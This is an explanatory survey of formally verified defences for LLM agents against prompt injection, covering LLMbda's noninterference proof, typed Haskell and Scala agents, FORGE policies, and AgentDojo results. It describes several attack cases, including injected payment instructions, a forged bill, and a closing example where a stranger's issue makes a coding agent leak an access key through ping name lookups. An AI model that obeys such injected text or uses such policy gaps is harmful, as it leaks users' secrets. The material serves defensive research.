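Garby and colleagues' language, LLMbda, has built-in operations for sending a message to a model, branching off a temporary conversation and clearing a conversation. A developer can use these to write the dual-model pattern as a short function instead of building it into the harness. Every value and every conversation has a label. If a model's reply contains code, the interpreter runs that code under the label of the conversation that produced it, so code that a model writes after reading a stranger's issue is untrusted from its first step.

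The main theorem is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. For every observer m, it states that

if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then ⟦C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦C₁, e₁⟧ₘ.

C is the conversation so far, e is the program, and ~ₘ means that two things look the same to observer m. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the final results as m sees them. The full statement also includes a label for the current point in the program. The formula means that if two starting points differ only in ways that m is not allowed to see, the results that m is allowed to see have compatible probabilities.

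This guarantee holds for every LLMbda program that contains no endorsement, including programs that run model-written code. It assumes nothing about that code, so it covers a model under an attacker's full control.

The proof constructs ω by imagining another way to run the program. This version skips every computation that the observer may not see and puts an empty value in its place. It produces each visible result at least as often as the real program does. It also behaves identically from both starting points, because it skips everything in which they differ. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the real probabilities, and ω₀ and ω₁ are those of the skipping version, then

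μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁,

which is exactly what compatibility requires.

Endorsement needs a different theorem, since its purpose is to let untrusted data affect trusted results. Garby and colleagues prove that it cannot also leak secrets:

IMaximal(m) ⇒ TIPNI(m).

The condition on the left means that observer m ignores integrity labels and is restricted only by confidentiality. The original guarantee holds for such an observer whatever the attacker writes and however the program endorses it. For example, if an agent endorses a forged bill, the attacker can choose which account receives the money but cannot use the endorsement to get the user's secret balance past a payment tool that checks for secrets. The same proof, with the two kinds of label exchanged, shows that integrity survives declassification.

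### The Lean proof

Garby and colleagues wrote the language, the theorems and the interpreter in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof. Their proof applies directly to the interpreter that calls the model. Often, a proof covers only a mathematical description of a system, and programmers may introduce errors when they write the working software separately. A third theorem states that the interpreter produces each result with exactly the probability that the mathematical definition gives. The researchers believe this is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about the program that actually runs.

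The proof assumes that each model reply is an independent random draw whose probabilities depend only on the conversation so far. In a live run, unverified code sends the conversation over the network and returns the reply. If the company that hosts the model kept text from one conversation and used it in another, a secret could travel by a route that the proof does not include.

The theorem also assumes that all data sources are inside the program. This was true in the tests, where the agent's eleven banking tools were LLMbda functions that updated a simulated account. The proof would not cover a real bank's server, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

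### Randori and CaMeL on banking tasks

The test agent, Randori, writes a complete plan as a program before it reads any live data. Its first attempt often contains mistakes, but an error message from a live run may include a stranger's text, and a plan repaired using that message would be untrusted. Randori therefore tests and corrects its plan on artificial data until it works, then runs it on live data. The plan may contain endorsements, which the model also chooses before it reads any live data.

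The banking part of AgentDojo has 16 tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. Garby and colleagues ran each pair three times with each of three models, or 1,296 attacked runs. Only the forged bill attack succeeded, in two runs. The researchers also reran CaMeL with two of the models. The table shows how many of 48 runs without an attack (16 tasks, three times each) completed the task.

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
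|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 31 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 | 18 |

With only 16 different tasks, the 95 per cent intervals extend about 19 to 27 percentage points either side, so the first two rows are indistinguishable. The gap between Randori and CaMeL with its checks on is larger, but the proof does not explain it. Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and it can also endorse the contents of a file, which 3 of the 16 tasks require. Without endorsement, it completed 26 runs with MiMo-v2.5 instead of 31.

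The security results mostly test the architecture. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the user's task gives the planner no reason to include. For example, the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, and the attacker injects an instruction to send money. The plan is complete before the agent reads the injection, and it contains no payment for the attacker to redirect. A system without labels would normally resist these attacks too.

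In the other 47 pairs, the calls in the plan could serve the attacker. Even with its checks off, CaMeL resisted the attacks in these pairs in all 141 runs with GPT-5.2 and in 138 of 141 with MiMo-v2.5. The benchmark therefore contains few attacks that only flow checks would stop, and Randori's score is weak evidence about the checks. The theorem is better evidence because it also covers attacks nobody has tried.

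Fixing the plan first is not always enough, even in the supposedly easy group. One task requires the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With checks off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with an option for each tool, so that it could carry out whatever instruction the file contained. The attacker's text could then determine which tool ran, and two attacks succeeded. With checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, though many did not finish.

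### Checking generated programs by type

LLMbda checks labels while a program runs. Another approach is to check the program's types before it runs. A program's type specifies the kind of value it produces, such as a number or a piece of text. A compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, rejects the program if its types are inconsistent. In some languages, the type also specifies what the program may do to the outside world.

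*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this idea in Haskell, where a program whose type is "integer" cannot access files or the network. In one example, a public calculator uses a model to write a program for each question, and a visitor tells it to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5. The model may write a program that does both, but the compiler rejects it because deleting files changes the program's type.

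Most agents need to do more than calculate, so the developer defines a type that permits only certain actions. In another example, an agent compiles a bibliography from DBLP, a database of computer science publications:

1. The developer provides functions that search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to the bibliography file.
2. The fetching function puts each entry in a wrapper that no other code can create. The function that writes to the file accepts only wrapped entries.
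3. The model writes a program using these functions. If the program tries to write an invented entry, it does not compile, and the model receives the error message and tries again.
4. Once the program compiles, it runs. It may ask the model to write a further program in response to what it finds, under the same restrictions or stricter ones.

On 100 topics, an ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 citations. The typed agent made no such errors in 925 citations.

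A revised version of the paper includes a proof that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents, as long as the compiler checks all generated code before it runs. The proof replaces each call to an agent with an ordinary function that returns the same code. The guarantee is exactly as strong as Haskell's.

To control information flow, the types require the agent to use LIO, an existing library that checks labels while the program runs. In the paper's first version, the researchers tested the system, then called TypeGuard, with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 15 and 7. With policies on, both systems resisted all 105 injections in each of two attack settings. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lost tasks to flows that no secure policy would allow,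 such as forwarding an untrusted channel's contents to a user mentioned in that channel.

In the revised version's tests on the same tasks, AgentDojo's standard attacks failed against both systems even with policies off, so those tests could not show whether the policies worked. In a separate adversarial test, the Haskell agents without policies resisted 57.8–84.5 per cent of injections, depending on the model. With policies, they resisted every injection, once the researchers discounted 29 runs in which the agent only opened a harmless fixed web address. The policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 67.2–75.9 per cent to 40.0–47.8 per cent.

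### Tracked capabilities in Scala

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, by Odersky and colleagues, uses types to track capabilities, which are unforgeable references. It relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of the Scala 3 language that records in a function's type every capability the function can use. A function with no capabilities is pure, so it can compute a result but cannot write a file, contact the network or print anything.

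The paper's system, TACIT, puts each secret in a wrapper called Classified. The agent's program may apply a pure function to the contents, but the result stays in the wrapper. The compiler therefore accepts a program that converts a secret to capital letters but rejects one that writes the secret to an ordinary file.

To summarise a confidential contract, the agent's program passes the wrapped text to a second model that the user trusts, and gets back a wrapped summary. If the program prints the summary, the user sees the text on their screen, while the agent receives only asterisks. The company that hosts the agent's main model never receives the contract.

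The researchers tested TACIT on a software project containing access keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 tasks with each of 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract secrets, for a total of 131 trials in each condition.

| Model | Trials without a leak, secrets wrapped | Trials without a leak, secrets unwrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 | 129 |
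| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 | 120 |

The stronger model leaked little even without the wrapper, and only when the user asked for the secrets. The wrapper did not reduce the share of tasks completed. Sonnet completed 99.2 per cent of tasks with it and 83.3 per cent without it, although the lower figure may be partly due to runs that reached a time or turn limit.

TACIT's guarantee is narrower than noninterference. It does not cover timing, so a program could reveal something about a secret by taking longer for some values than others. It also does not stop an injection from misusing a capability the agent legitimately holds, such as permission to overwrite a file. The most serious limit for coding agents is that Scala's checks end when the agent starts another program. From then on, safety depends on the list of permitted commands, unless the developer adds a sandbox.

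*LACUNA* (2026) uses the same Scala feature for agents that fill gaps in a developer's program. An agent may use only the capabilities available at the gap, so the developer controls its authority by choosing where to leave the gap.

### Policies over a record of events

The Haskell and Scala systems require the agent to write programs in a particular language. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which works with existing agents. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE checks it against a policy written in Datalog, a language of logical rules that always gives a definite answer in finite time. One rule is

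Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a),

where a is the proposed action. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, and secrecy spreads in the same way. The rule can therefore follow a chain of any length, even through several agents.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that its records accurately describe the relevant events and dependencies. FORGE can miss a forbidden path if the graph lacks an arrow, whereas an unnecessary arrow only causes more blocking.

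This guarantee is weaker than noninterference because it covers only the actions an agent takes. An agent that stays silent when the salary is low reveals something about the salary without taking any action that FORGE could deny. In return, FORGE can enforce rules unrelated to secrecy. In one case study, it stops a coding agent from uploading its changes until security scans have checked every recent edit.

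Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Every agent in the table received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The figures are averages of five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
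| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FIDES's policy blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy instead checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the call's destination or target came from an acceptable source. The provenance policy allowed almost twice as much work with the same monitor and formal guarantee. The formal guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of how useful an agent will be, which depends heavily on the policy.

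Some of the remaining successes were calls that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted. The rest concerned the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check in this test.

Policies for delegation can have formal guarantees too. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines rules for combining restrictions so that an agent cannot gain authority by passing work to another. A proof about how rules combine does not ensure that the running system always applies them. In the paper's evaluation, the system intervened on 94.8 per cent of events that violated the policy, and the rest went ahead.

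### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that the proof does not establish, mainly that labels are correct, tools behave as described, every relevant action passes through a check, and the policy matches what people intended. The coding agent could violate any of these assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could be false for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Labels are correct | A customer's bug report in the private repository has the label "trusted" |
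| Tools are honest | A tool that claims only to read files also uploads them |
| Every relevant action passes through a check | A shell command starts a program that opens its own network connection |
| The policy says what people meant | The policy accepts an approval even if the developer saw only part of the comment |

If a developer makes such a mistake, the theorem is still true of the system it describes, but the developer is running a different system.

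In LLMbda, a plan without endorsement cannot bypass the checks in its tools, even if an attacker controls the model that wrote it. But this protection depends on the developer labeling each source correctly and putting a check at every sensitive sink. For third-party tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or having labels certified beforehand. They hope that some labels can eventually be verified against a tool's code.

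The policy is the hardest part to verify, because no program can check it against intentions that nobody wrote down. FORGE can use a model to translate rules from English into Datalog, but the translation is not guaranteed to be correct. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every English requirement has a matching rule and that every rule follows from a requirement. Both checks can still pass if the English version leaves something out.

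FORGE's guarantee also does not cover any policy that lets an agent change the policy or the monitor, so the coding agent's settings tool would have to be unable to change its approval rule for the guarantee to apply.

### A name lookup that the policy missed

Suppose the coding agent runs in a system with a noninterference proof. The developer has labelled the private repository correctly and placed checks on public comments and web requests. However, the developer treats ping as a harmless local test, as Claude Code's developers once did, so the policy exempts it from these checks.

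A stranger's issue can then use the same attack, persuading the agent to ping a name that contains an access key from the private repository. Two runs with different keys would look like this:

| What an outsider could see | Key begins with a7f3 | Key begins with 9c20 |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | "I could not reproduce this crash." | "I could not reproduce this crash." |
| Web requests | None | None |
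| Name that reaches the attacker's server | Begins with a7f3 | Begins with 9c20 |

The first two rows are the same in both runs, as the theorem guarantees. The third row differs, but the proof does not cover it because the observer in the theorem cannot see name lookups. Rechecking the proof would reveal no error, and neither would testing the comments for leaks.

The developer could add name lookups to the outputs that the policy controls, and the same theorem would then cover them. Running shell commands without any network access would be safer, because the developer would not have to think of every kind of request that a command might make.
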